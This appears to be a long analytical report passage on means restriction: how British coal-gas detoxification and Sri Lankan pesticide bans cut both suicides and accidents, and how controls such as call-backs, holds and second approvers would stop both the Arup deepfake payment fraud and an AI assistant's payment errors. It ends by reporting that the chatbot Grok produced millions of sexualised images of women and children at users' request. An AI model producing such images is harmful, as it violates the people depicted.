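For much of the twentieth century, British households cooked and heated with gas made from coal. It contained carbon monoxide, so a leak or an unlit burner could kill. *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Lester's review of research on access to lethal methods, reports that the gas was also involved in 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales in 1958, about half. The gas industry then gradually removed the carbon monoxide and switched to natural gas, which contains none. In 1977, only eight people killed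 themselves with gas.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, analysed suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. As the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas fell, gas suicides fell markedly among men and women of every age group. Kreitman concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely, and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such changes.

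Accidental gas deaths fell too. They would have risen if the fall in recorded suicides had come from coroners starting to record suicides as accidents. In 1960, coal gas accidentally killed 917 people in their homes in England and Wales, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1961), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Deaths from accidental poisoning by any gas or vapour, a wider category, fell from 1,400 in 1963 to 924 in 1965 (Hansard, 1966). For the 1970s, Hansard (1981) lists deaths from gas-induced carbon monoxide poisoning by intent. The table shows every other year.

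| Year | Suicide | Accidental | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 511 | 262 | 38 |
| 1972 | 197 | 123 | 16 |
| 1974 | 50 | 81 | 4 |
| 1976 | 14 | 79 | 3 |
| 1978 | 11 | 66 | 1 |

Between 1970 and 1978, suicides fell by 98% and accidental deaths by 75%, so the same change in the gas supply reduced both. Accidental deaths probably levelled off because a faulty heater can produce carbon monoxide when it burns natural gas. They rose to 114 in 1979, when officials adopted a new version of the International Classification of Diseases, but the government did not think the new coding fully explained the increase.

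Some people may have switched to other methods. Lester's figures show that suicides by all other methods rose by 1,275 between 1958 and 1977, which offset about half of the fall in gas suicides. Total suicides still fell by about a quarter. Rising unemployment, rather than switching, may explain part of the increase in other methods. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicides from 1955 to 1980, though they thought the relationship was complex and probably largely indirect.

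Most gas suicides among men in England and Wales from 1919 to 1935 were additional deaths. *Suicide epidemics* shows that the rate of gas suicides rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000 men over this period, while the rate of suicides by other methods fell only from 21.0 to 20.1. If men had merely switched methods, other suicides should have fallen by about as much as gas suicides rose.

Results from other countries are more mixed. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared, but the overall suicide rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973. Lester found evidence of displacement, whereas the criminologists Clarke and Mayhew argued that Dutch suicides were already increasing and that this hid the benefit. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on gas, pesticides, car exhaust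 and medicines in 26 countries. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries for which a change could be calculated, but suicides by other methods rose in eight.

To test for displacement, Lim and colleagues plotted the change in suicides by the restricted poison against the change in suicides by other methods. If every prevented suicide had led to one by another method, the slope would have been −1. They found a slope of −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14), so the data rule out complete displacement but are compatible with a modest amount. The test can't separate the effect of a restriction from other changes in those years. Only four of the studies used an interrupted time series, a stronger design that checks whether a trend shifts when the measure begins.

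### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Farming families in Sri Lanka often keep pesticides at home, and in the mid-1990s pesticides accounted for about 80% of suicides there. Between 2008 and 2011, the government phased out imports of three highly toxic products. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to compare suicides after the bans with the trend from 2001 to 2010. There were 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 than the trend predicted, 394 more by other methods and 495 fewer overall. These figures come from separate statistical models, so they don't add up exactly. Unemployment was falling and health care may have been improving, but Knipe and colleagues considered both unlikely to explain such an abrupt change.

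*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) studied 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. Among those who had swallowed a pesticide, 10.9% died before the pesticide bans and 3.9% afterwards. Some people switched to household chemicals or medicines, but the share of all patients who died still fell from 6.5% to 1.7%. Switching to a less dangerous method can thus save lives even if the number of attempts stays the same.

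The government later restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. Pesticides' share of self-poisonings did not change afterwards, and a higher proportion of patients poisoned by pesticides died. The earlier bans therefore saved lives by removing the products most likely to kill, not by restricting pesticides in general.

Both Sri Lankan studies cover only deliberate poisoning, so they don't show how many farm workers or children the bans saved from unintended poisoning. They do support the claim that a measure can reduce deliberate harm without changing anyone's intentions. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that Sri Lanka has cut its suicide rate by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly by regulating pesticides.

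### Gun storage

Grossman and colleagues examined both kinds of harm in *Gun storage practices and risk of youth suicide and unintentional firearm injuries* (2005), a case-control study, which starts with events that have already happened and looks back for differences. They compared guns involved in young people's suicide attempts and unintentional injuries with other household guns, and asked whether the owners had kept each gun locked, kept it unloaded or locked its ammunition. *Association of Increased Safe Household Firearm Storage With Firearm Suicide* (2019) reports that both kinds of injury are less likely in homes that keep all guns locked, and starts from this finding to simulate how many deaths better storage would prevent.

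This evidence is weaker than the evidence on gas. Nobody randomly assigned households to lock their guns, and parents who do so may also supervise their children more closely or notice sooner that a teenager is in trouble. But a lock could plausibly prevent both kinds of injury, because neither a curious six-year-old nor a suicidal teenager should have the key. It would not stop the adult who owns the gun, since that person can unlock it.

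Research in this field varies more in quality than in its findings. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. They concluded that several kinds of restriction work, including bans on highly hazardous pesticides, but rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. They found that recent reviews of gun restrictions suggest small effects and have methodological limitations.

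### Where intent still matters

Some measures work mainly against either unintended or deliberate harm. A child-resistant cap keeps a toddler out of a bottle of tablets, but it does little to stop an adult who means to take an overdose, because adults have to be able to open it. An "Are you sure?" message on a banking screen may alert a customer who has typed the wrong amount, but a thief will simply click yes. Prison sentences may deter a thief but can't prevent typing errors.

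Other measures reduce both kinds of harm by different amounts. In 1975, American cars began to carry catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from exhaust. Mott, Wolfe and colleagues estimated the effect from 1968–1998 death records in *National Vehicle Emissions Policies and Practices and Declining US Carbon Monoxide-Related Mortality*. After the converters arrived, unintentional deaths from car exhaust fell by an estimated 81%, but suicides fell by only 43%, probably because somebody exposed by mistake does nothing to make up for the weaker gas, whereas a person who intends to die may persist. The switch to natural gas removed the poison from the supply completely, so persistence made no difference.

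The results for handgun laws were more uneven. Lester and a colleague scored the strictness of these laws in 48 American states in 1968. States with stricter laws had fewer gun suicides, but the association with gun homicides was not statistically significant, and accidental gun deaths didn't show the expected pattern either. Limits on buying and selling handguns were associated with fewer gun suicides, while limits on carrying them were not, which makes sense because most gun suicides happen at home. Correlations between states can't prove what caused the differences, but they give a reason not to assume that a measure works for every intent just because the weapon is the same.

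### Component causes

Epidemiologists use the sufficient-component cause model, which Kenneth Rothman published in 1976, to explain how one measure can prevent harms with different origins. In this model, each harm results from a set of factors, called component causes, that together are enough to produce it. Different sets can produce the same harm, and one factor can belong to several sets. Removing that factor prevents every case that needed it, whatever the other factors were.

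In an example with invented figures, a company makes 100 wrongful payments in a year. Sixty are frauds by people posing as suppliers, and the other 40 are errors by an AI assistant that prepares payments. The company has no second-channel confirmation, so nobody checks the payment details by a separate route, such as ringing the supplier on a number already on file. This gap is a component cause of 45 of the frauds and 20 of the errors.

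A check would not have stopped the remaining 35 payments. In 15 of the frauds, the thief had an accomplice at the supplier, who would have confirmed the false details. In 20 of the errors, the assistant paid a genuine invoice twice, and the supplier would have confirmed the account and the amount.

| | Fraud | AI assistant's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful payments | 60 | 40 | 100 |
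| Payments that a perfect check prevents | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Payments that a check prevents if it works 80% of the time | 36 | 16 | 52 |

Suppose all the payments are the same size and the 80% check costs as much as losing 40 of them. A fraud team that counts only the 36 frauds would reject the check, and so would a software team that counts only the 16 errors. A planner who counts all 52 would adopt it.

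Displacement could reverse that decision. If half of the 36 blocked fraudsters (roughly the offset in the British gas figures) found another way to steal the same amount, the check would prevent only 18 frauds. It would still prevent 16 errors, since faults don't adapt. Preventing those 34 losses would save less than the check costs. The company therefore needs to estimate displacement, but only for deliberate harm.

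The shares of harm that analysts attribute to component causes can correctly add up to more than 100%. In the example, fraudsters are a component cause of 60% of the wrongful payments, the assistant's errors of 40% and the missing check of 65%, which makes 165%. A fraud that the check would have stopped needed both the fraudster and the missing check, so it counts under both. Misuse and accidents happen to divide the payments into 60% and 40%, which can give the false impression that no other cause contributed.

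For the same reason, planners can't add up the benefits of several measures. Suppose a rule that two employees must approve each payment would prevent 50 wrongful payments by itself. The rule and a perfect check together would prevent between 65 and 100, depending on how many payments both would have stopped, which is fewer than the 115 obtained by adding their separate benefits.

The model's accuracy depends on the analyst's judgement about what would have happened without each component. The example gives the numbers, but in a real company someone would have to go through the payments and decide which ones a phone call would have stopped.

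### When planners can ignore intent

Planners can leave intent out of the choice of a measure if three conditions hold:

1. The deliberate and unintended harms pass through the same mechanism. Coal gas killed people by carbon monoxide poisoning whether they had turned on the tap deliberately or forgotten to light the burner.
2. The measure acts on that mechanism. Natural gas removed the poison, but Sri Lanka's restrictions on less toxic pesticides left more dangerous ones on sale.
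3. Determined people cannot cheaply go round the measure. A child-resistant cap fails here, although it acts on the right mechanism.

Whether the last condition holds depends on the people as well as the measure. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, so even a small obstacle can prevent some of them. In 1998, England and Wales limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack. People could still buy more at a second shop, but Lim and colleagues report that paracetamol suicides fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009. Steeg and colleagues, however, describe the effects of such limits on deaths as mixed.

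Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, used the gas figures to argue that blocking opportunities should work against crime as well. They reasoned that if removing one method can prevent suicide, which seems to come from deep inner motives, then removing opportunities should also prevent crimes with shallower motives. The argument is convincing for opportunists but less so for people who make a living from fraud, because they can plan for weeks and learn from each failure, and online attackers can often try another target with almost no extra effort or expense.

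Small details can also decide whether people can get round a measure. A confirmation call meets all three conditions if the employee uses a number the company already had on file, because the thief would then have to take over the supplier's phone line or recruit someone who answers it. If the employee calls the number on the false invoice, the thief can simply answer the call.

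## Deepfake payment fraud, phase by phase

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent thieves HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The colleagues were deepfakes, synthetic images or voices that imitate real people. The fraud was plainly misuse, so it is a hard test of whether measures against thieves would also catch honest mistakes.

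### The Arup fraud

The finance employee received the first message in mid-January, according to South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. It seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and concerned a secret transaction. The employee then received an invitation to a group video conference. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* adds that four to six staff appeared to be on the call, and that the fake chief financial officer spent most of it giving instructions and then left in a hurry. The thieves also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and told other Arup employees to attend the meeting.

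Police told reporters that the thieves had taken video and audio of the real executives from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The thieves had prepared the footage in advance, so it could not respond to the employee. After the call, they sent further payment instructions by instant message, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024.

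Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging HK$13.3 million per transfer. Staff discovered the deception when they contacted headquarters, according to the Macao SAR Government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam*. Police received a report on 29 January. They had made no arrests when they announced the case in early February, and in June they were still investigating.

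Arup put the total cost at £25.4 million, which covers the fraud "along with its associated costs" (Arup, 2024). The thieves took HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), worth about £20 million at the time, so the other £5 million or so presumably went on the investigation and response. The firm hired outside experts and concluded that the fraud was an isolated incident, according to Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the year to March 2025. Those accounts list no recovery among the year's exceptional items, which suggests that little or no money came back after March 2024.

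Some later accounts make the deepfake sound more capable than it was. In the World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025), the employee pays "after thorough discussion" and learns the truth only weeks later. But police said there was no interaction, and the police report came only about two weeks after the first message. This matters because a recording that can't answer questions is much easier to expose than a live imitation.

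Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum interview *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Nobody had broken into Arup's systems. Arup's chair, Jerome Frost, wrote in the company's *Financial Statement 2024* that the criminals had faked signatures as well as voices and images. So software that recognised fake video would have addressed only part of the deception.

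### A fraud in Singapore and an attempt at Ferrari

*Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) describes a similar fraud in Singapore that ended much better for the company. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp about a supposed restructuring. A fake lawyer then stressed confidentiality and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day the director joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive, among others.

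On 26 March, the director sent more than US$499,000 to a local company's account. It was a mule account, which thieves use to receive stolen money without using their own names. The thieves moved more than US$494,000 of the money to Hong Kong. When they asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, the director became suspicious and alerted the bank, HSBC, which immediately told the police. By 28 March, police in Hong Kong had blocked the full amount sent there, and police in Singapore had seized the remaining US$5,000 or so.

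The Singapore police describe this money as recovered. In a footnote to their statistics for the first half of 2025, they explained that "recovered" means police have frozen the money, not that victims have it back. A victim may still have to wait for an investigation or a court before receiving anything.

Thieves who tried to defraud the carmaker Ferrari with a deepfake got nothing. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) relies on anonymous sources familiar with the episode. An executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition from an unfamiliar number. They appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed slight mechanical intonations and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung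 up.

| | Arup, 2024 | Singapore company, 2025 | Ferrari, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded video of several colleagues | Video of the chief executive and others | Live voice of the chief executive |
| Reason given for secrecy | A secret transaction | A restructuring, with a non-disclosure agreement | An acquisition, with a non-disclosure agreement to follow |
| What exposed it | Contact with headquarters | A request for more money | A personal question |
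| Payments before that | 15 | 1 | None |
| Amount sent | US$25.6 million | Over US$499,000 | None |

In each case the thieves had prepared a reason for the victim not to talk to anyone. A company can counter this with a rule that every payment goes through its usual checks, no matter who demands secrecy.

### Setting up the matrix

The matrix below covers Arup's loss of money, and the event is the moment a payment leaves. Arup sent 15 payments over about a week, so the event phase runs from the first payment to the last. Calling back on a known number is a pre-event measure for a single invoice, but it appears in the event phase here because it can still limit the loss after the first payment.

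The last column of each table compares the fraud with an invented case in which the real chief financial officer orders 15 genuine payments. An AI assistant preparing them misreads the instructions and enters the wrong account numbers, and the employee releases the payments without noticing. A "yes" means that the entry would also belong in the matrix for that mistake and that the same measure would help.

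Police and Arup have described the deception in far more detail than the firm's payment controls, so several entries about those controls are inferred from the fact that all 15 payments went through.

### Before the first payment

| Column | Entry | Basis | Possible measure | Same after an honest AI error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff tend not to question a senior manager | Inferred | Managers tell staff to check large requests, including their own | No |
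| AI system | Software that copies faces and voices was easy to obtain | Documented | Suppliers refuse to imitate a person without consent | No |
| Technical surroundings | YouTube held video and audio of the executives | Documented | Executives publish less footage | No |
| Technical surroundings | The thieves had the use of five local bank accounts | Documented | Banks check who opens and controls each account | No |
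| Rules and organisations | One employee had authority to release very large sums to new accounts | Inferred | A low limit on what one person can release | Yes |

Removing public footage would achieve little. Voice cloning needs only 20 to 30 seconds of audio, according to the World Economic Forum's article on detection, and the head of a large company can hardly avoid speaking in public for that long.

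Restricting the tools is also difficult. After the fraud, Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software. It wasn't very convincing, but criminals can buy better software. The Record reported that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had found more than ten suppliers on Telegram selling deepfake software specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. Suppliers of commercial voice software can stop casual misuse by requiring consent, but such a rule has no effect on suppliers whose customers are criminals.

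Checks on advertising matter more for frauds that use deepfake videos of officials or celebrities to promote false investments to the public. Hong Kong police identified 21 deepfake videos impersonating such people between November 2023 and May 2024, and platforms removed all of them at the police's request. The thieves who targeted Arup wrote to the employee directly, so checks on advertising would not have detected the fraud.

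Bank accounts are a better target, because thieves need one to receive stolen transfers. Banks already check who opens accounts, with mixed success. The Standard's *Three arrested, $274m seized as police uncover cross-border money laundering ring* describes a group that brought people from mainland China to open accounts with Hong Kong's digital banks and used recorded selfie videos to get past the facial checks. Thieves can use false video to deceive the bank as well as the company. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* reports that the police crackdown of January 2026 covered 69 cases with total losses above HK$214 million. Tighter checks on account holders would not help with the assistant's mistake, since the wrong account would probably belong to an honest stranger.

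Only the last entry in the table, a limit on what one person can release, applies fully to both cases. The limit applies regardless of why the payment is wrong, and a company can set it without knowing anything about deepfakes.

### While the payments are leaving

| Column | Entry | Basis | Possible measure | Same after an honest AI error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The employee did not confirm the payments with the real officer before sending them | Inferred | A call-back on a known number, covering the amount and account | Yes |
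| AI system | The recorded figures could not respond to the employee | Documented | A question that only the real person could answer | No |
| Technical surroundings | The banks let large first payments to new accounts leave at once | Inferred | A hold on such payments | Yes |
| Rules and organisations | Nobody independent of the call had to approve each payment | Inferred | A second approver who works from separate evidence | Yes |

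#### Recognising a deepfake

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. The World Economic Forum's article puts their accuracy at 55–60%, when guessing would score 50%. Detection software does better in favourable conditions. The article reports 94–96% accuracy for systems that analyse voice, video and behaviour together, but a drop of 45–50% in the accuracy of leading systems on deepfakes from outside the laboratory. Whether that drop is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, a system that started at 95% would end up close to guessing. The article, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, does not identify the studies behind these figures, so they are a rough guide at best.

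Even a reliable detector would raise mostly false alarms if it checked every call, because fake calls are rare. Suppose a firm's staff make 10,000 video calls a month, one of which is fake, and the software classifies 95% of real calls and 95% of fake ones correctly. It will probably flag the fake call, but it will also flag about 500 real ones, and staff will soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the firm runs the software only on the 50 calls in which somebody requests a payment, it can expect two or three false alarms. Staff could manage that many, but they could just as well ring back after all 50 calls without using the software.

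Asking questions costs less than using software. Hong Kong police suggest asking the other person to turn their head and testing them through the content of the conversation. Either would probably have exposed the Arup recording. Ferrari's thief could hold a conversation, so the executive had to ask about something the thief didn't know. Such questions become less useful as imitations improve and as thieves read more of their targets' private messages, since a stolen email might contain the title of the book. They also work only if the employee becomes suspicious or makes a habit of asking everyone. They wouldn't prevent the assistant's mistake, because the officer in that case is genuine.

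Training makes suspicion more likely but does not guarantee it. In a phishing exercise across hundreds of Hong Kong organisations, more than one in eight participating employees clicked on a malicious link, and nearly half of those who clicked then submitted personal data (Wong, 2026). A thief who can approach several employees, as the thief in the Arup case did, needs only one to comply.

#### Calling back

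Contact with headquarters exposed the Arup fraud, but only after the last payment. This is good evidence that the same contact before the first payment would have prevented the whole loss. The evidence comes from a single firm, and no experiment has compared Arup staff who had to ring back with staff who did not. Still, it is easy to see how ringing back would work, because the thieves controlled the email, the messages and the video, but not the real officer's telephone.

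The call can also catch mistakes if the employee reads out each amount and account number, so that the officer or someone in the officer's team can compare them with the original instruction. Asking only "Did you ask me to make some payments?" would expose the thieves, but it would miss the error in the invented case because the real officer would say yes.

A call-back is an active measure, so busy staff may skip it. A company can make skipping it harder by setting its payment software to block payments until a second person has recorded the call.

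Thieves who meet a call-back can easily move on to another company. According to Lepido, news emerged in May 2024 that the head of the advertising group WPP had also been targeted in an elaborate imitation on a Teams call, which failed. A call-back still protects the firm that uses it, even if some thefts shift to other firms.

#### A second approver

Most large companies can require two people to approve a payment, but the Arup case shows how this could fail. The thieves told other employees to attend the meeting, so a second approver might have seen the same fake officer and also approved the payment. For this safeguard to work, the second approver needs evidence that didn't come from the thieves.

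To catch a mistake by the AI assistant, one of the approvers likewise has to open the original instruction. If the assistant misreads it and shows both approvers its own summary, the payment will look correct to both. Requiring the second approver to check the request at its source therefore guards against both the thief and the assistant's mistakes, while requiring only two signatures may not guard against either.

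#### Holding the payment

A hold gives people time to notice a fraud, so its value depends on how quickly they notice. Suppose Arup's payments left at an even rate over seven days and staff contacted headquarters right after the last one. If the bank had held each payment for 24 hours, about a seventh of the money, or HK$29 million, would still have been in Arup's account. With a 72-hour hold, about three-sevenths, or HK$86 million, would have been there. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

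In Singapore the director noticed the fraud a day after paying, so a two-day hold might have saved the money without help from the police. But the thieves gave themselves away by asking for more money, and they might have waited to ask until the first payment arrived. Holds also delay legitimate payments. A company can limit these delays by holding a payment only if it is the first to a new account and above a certain size. That rule would have covered at least five of Arup's 15 payments.

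A hold works better if someone uses the time to question the payer. Since 2023, Hong Kong police and banks have analysed the transaction patterns of mule accounts and contacted people who seem to be paying thieves. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that police and banks intervened in 4,060 cases in 2025 and intercepted HK$480 million, 158.4% more than in 2024.

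The centre credits these interventions with nearly half of that year's HK$1.03 billion fall in losses from deception. This seems too generous. The scheme had already intercepted about HK$186 million in 2024, so only the increase of HK$294 million, about 29% of the fall, can help to explain why losses were lower in 2025. Even the 29% figure assumes that the victims would otherwise have lost all the money, but some might have become suspicious without a call from the police.

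### After the money has gone

| Column | Entry | Basis | Possible measure | Same after an honest AI error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff discovered the problem only after all 15 payments | Documented | A daily comparison of payments with original requests | Yes |
| AI system | Nothing in the recording identified who had made it | Inferred | Suppliers keep records that investigators can obtain | No |
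| Technical surroundings | The thieves could move money out of the five accounts before anyone froze them | Inferred | Banks trace and block transfers across borders | Partly |
| Rules and organisations | Arup bore a cost of £25.4 million | Documented | Insurance, or a law that shares the loss | Partly |

#### Speed

Arup's thieves had up to about a week to move the first payments. In the Singapore case, the police heard about the fraud a day after the single payment, and by the end of the next day they and their Hong Kong colleagues had blocked practically all of the money. This speed very probably helped, since the thieves had already sent 99% of the money abroad. But the two cases also differ in the size of the theft, the number of accounts and the year, and two cases are too few to estimate a recovery rate for each day of delay.

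By 2025, police were also better prepared to work across borders. In October 2024, anti-scam centres in seven jurisdictions, including Singapore and Hong Kong, set up the FRONTIER+ network, which has since grown to 13 members. INTERPOL runs a channel for stopping payments between countries. After a Singapore trading company reported a case on 15 January 2025, police used this channel to work with the authorities in the United Arab Emirates and recovered the full amount, more than S$300,000 (Singapore Police Force, *International Cooperation Leading To The Recovery Of More Than Sgd 300,000*, 2025). Police forces have a reason to publicise their successes, so these cases don't show how often tracing fails.

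To reverse a mistaken payment, a bank can take many of the same steps as it would for fraud, such as identifying the receiving account and asking the other bank to stop the money. Police can freeze the proceeds of a crime, but receiving money by mistake isn't a crime, so the sender may have to ask for it back or sue. However, an accidental recipient is less likely than a fraudster to send the money abroad within hours.

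In either case, the first step is to notice the problem. A daily comparison with the original requests would have revealed the wrong account numbers after the first day. Detecting the theft would have required checking a source other than the employee's messages, such as the real officer's own records, which would have shown no such request.

#### Laws that share the loss

Several governments have decided that banks, and sometimes telephone companies and online platforms, should bear part of victims' losses. This gives firms that can block a fraud a financial reason to do so.

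| Law | How it moves the cost | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: mandatory reimbursement | The victim's bank refunds the victim, and the receiving bank pays half | £85,000 per claim; consumers, very small businesses and small charities; payments within the country | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore: Shared Responsibility Framework | The bank pays if it neglected set duties; if it did not, a telephone company that neglected its own pays | Phishing in which thieves use stolen log-in details to take the money themselves | In force since December 2024 |
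| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telephone companies and platforms that fail to take reasonable steps face fines and claims for compensation | Consumers and small businesses | Passed in February 2025; binds an industry only after a minister designates it |
| European Union: Payment Services Regulation | Banks refund consumers who were deceived by someone posing as their bank; platforms that ignore reported fraud may have to repay the banks | Mainly consumers | Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025; duties begin after a transition period |

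The British rule creates the simplest incentive by making the bank that holds the mule account pay half the refund. That bank used to lose nothing when a thief emptied the account, so the rule gives it a reason to examine new accounts more closely, which no single victim could have persuaded it to do. Singapore's framework instead specifies each firm's duties, such as sending customers immediate alerts, and leaves the loss with the victim if every firm fulfilled them.

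Refunds could make customers less careful, much as Peltzman feared that safer cars would make drivers reckless. To allow for this, the British rule lets banks deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse one if the customer was grossly negligent, though neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. A high refund rate would show only that victims are getting their money back. To find out whether the rule prevents fraud, regulators would have to check whether thieves were stealing less for a given volume of payments.

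These four laws are designed for households and small firms, not for a company like Arup. Arup is too large for the British and Australian schemes, and a framework like Singapore's would not cover it because its own employee made the payments. Households and small firms usually lose far less than Arup did. In the first half of 2025, 55.7% of scam cases in Singapore involved less than S$2,000, while about 5% involved S$100,000 or more. A large company has to rely on its own controls, its contract with its bank and its insurance.

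The laws also divide cases by intent. A British customer who types the wrong account number has no right to a refund under the reimbursement rule, because nobody deceived them. This is reasonable, since a bank can be expected to look for mule accounts but can hardly prevent its customers' typing errors. But a company that relies on insurance or reimbursement should therefore check whether it is covered for an AI assistant's errors as well as for theft.

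### How much of the loss involves AI

Deepfakes feature in very few recorded frauds in Hong Kong. In June 2024, a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in a year. The government replied that police had received three cases since they began counting in 2023. One was the Arup case. In another, involving HK$200,000, a group used face-swapping software to apply for loans. In the third, thieves again imitated a chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, on a video call of nearly 30 minutes, and asked for nearly HK$4 million. Both claims could be correct, because police may count reported crimes while companies that sell identity checks count something else, such as attempts.

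Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams in the first five months of 2026, according to the Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). They recorded 11,565 technology crimes over the same period, with losses of HK$2.07 billion. In 2025, deception of all kinds cost victims in Hong Kong about HK$8.1 billion.

The figure of zero is probably too low. The Hong Kong Government told another legislator that police keep no separate figures on AI use in blackmail because they regard AI as a tool, not a category of crime. Victims also may not realise that a voice was synthetic. Thieves also still use video. In 2026, a victim in Singapore joined a fake Zoom conference about the Strait of Hormuz that appeared to include Singapore's prime minister and president, according to the South China Morning Post.

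But impersonators can also steal large sums without any sign of a deepfake appearing in the statistics. In the largest case in the January 2026 crackdown on mule accounts, a senior director at a multinational company sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the chief executive.

The United States has the most detailed figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly US$21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. IC3 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and found 22,364, about 2% of the total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The table combines these reports with IC3's loss figures for each type of crime and the AI-related losses in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big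 debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Reported losses, United States, 2025 | Total | Linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | Nearly US$21 billion | Nearly US$893 million | About 4% |
| Investment fraud | US$8.6 billion | US$632 million | About 7% |
| Business email compromise | US$3 billion | Over US$30 million | About 1% |

The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a payment from a company. One more theft the size of Arup's would nearly have doubled the AI-related losses in this category, so the percentage could change sharply from year to year.

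The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. iTnews went further and took the 7% figure for investment fraud as a sign that most victims don't recognise AI when thieves use it. The figure can't support that conclusion, because it would look the same if most thieves didn't use AI. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

A company deciding how to protect its payments doesn't need to know AI's exact share of fraud losses. If AI accounts for 1% of losses from business email compromise, a deepfake detector can address at most that 1%, while a call-back or an independent second approver can also stop thieves who write an ordinary email. Even if the true share is 30%, the other 70% of losses come from frauds with no deepfake to detect.

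## Incidents that fit both labels: sexual images, a chatbot suicide case and a hijacked support assistant

The thieves who stole from Arup used their own software to imitate its executives, so nobody could blame the firm's technology. Responsibility is harder to divide when a company's own product does harm at a user's request, as happened with xAI's Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's support assistant. In each case, some people blamed the user and others blamed the product.

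### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and users can ask it to alter photos. On 29 December 2025, according to Newswav, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually.

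In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. To estimate how many were sexualised, they ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) took a random sample instead. There were also two smaller analyses, one in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and one by the researcher Genevieve Oh, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

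| Source | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
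| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours of posts | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

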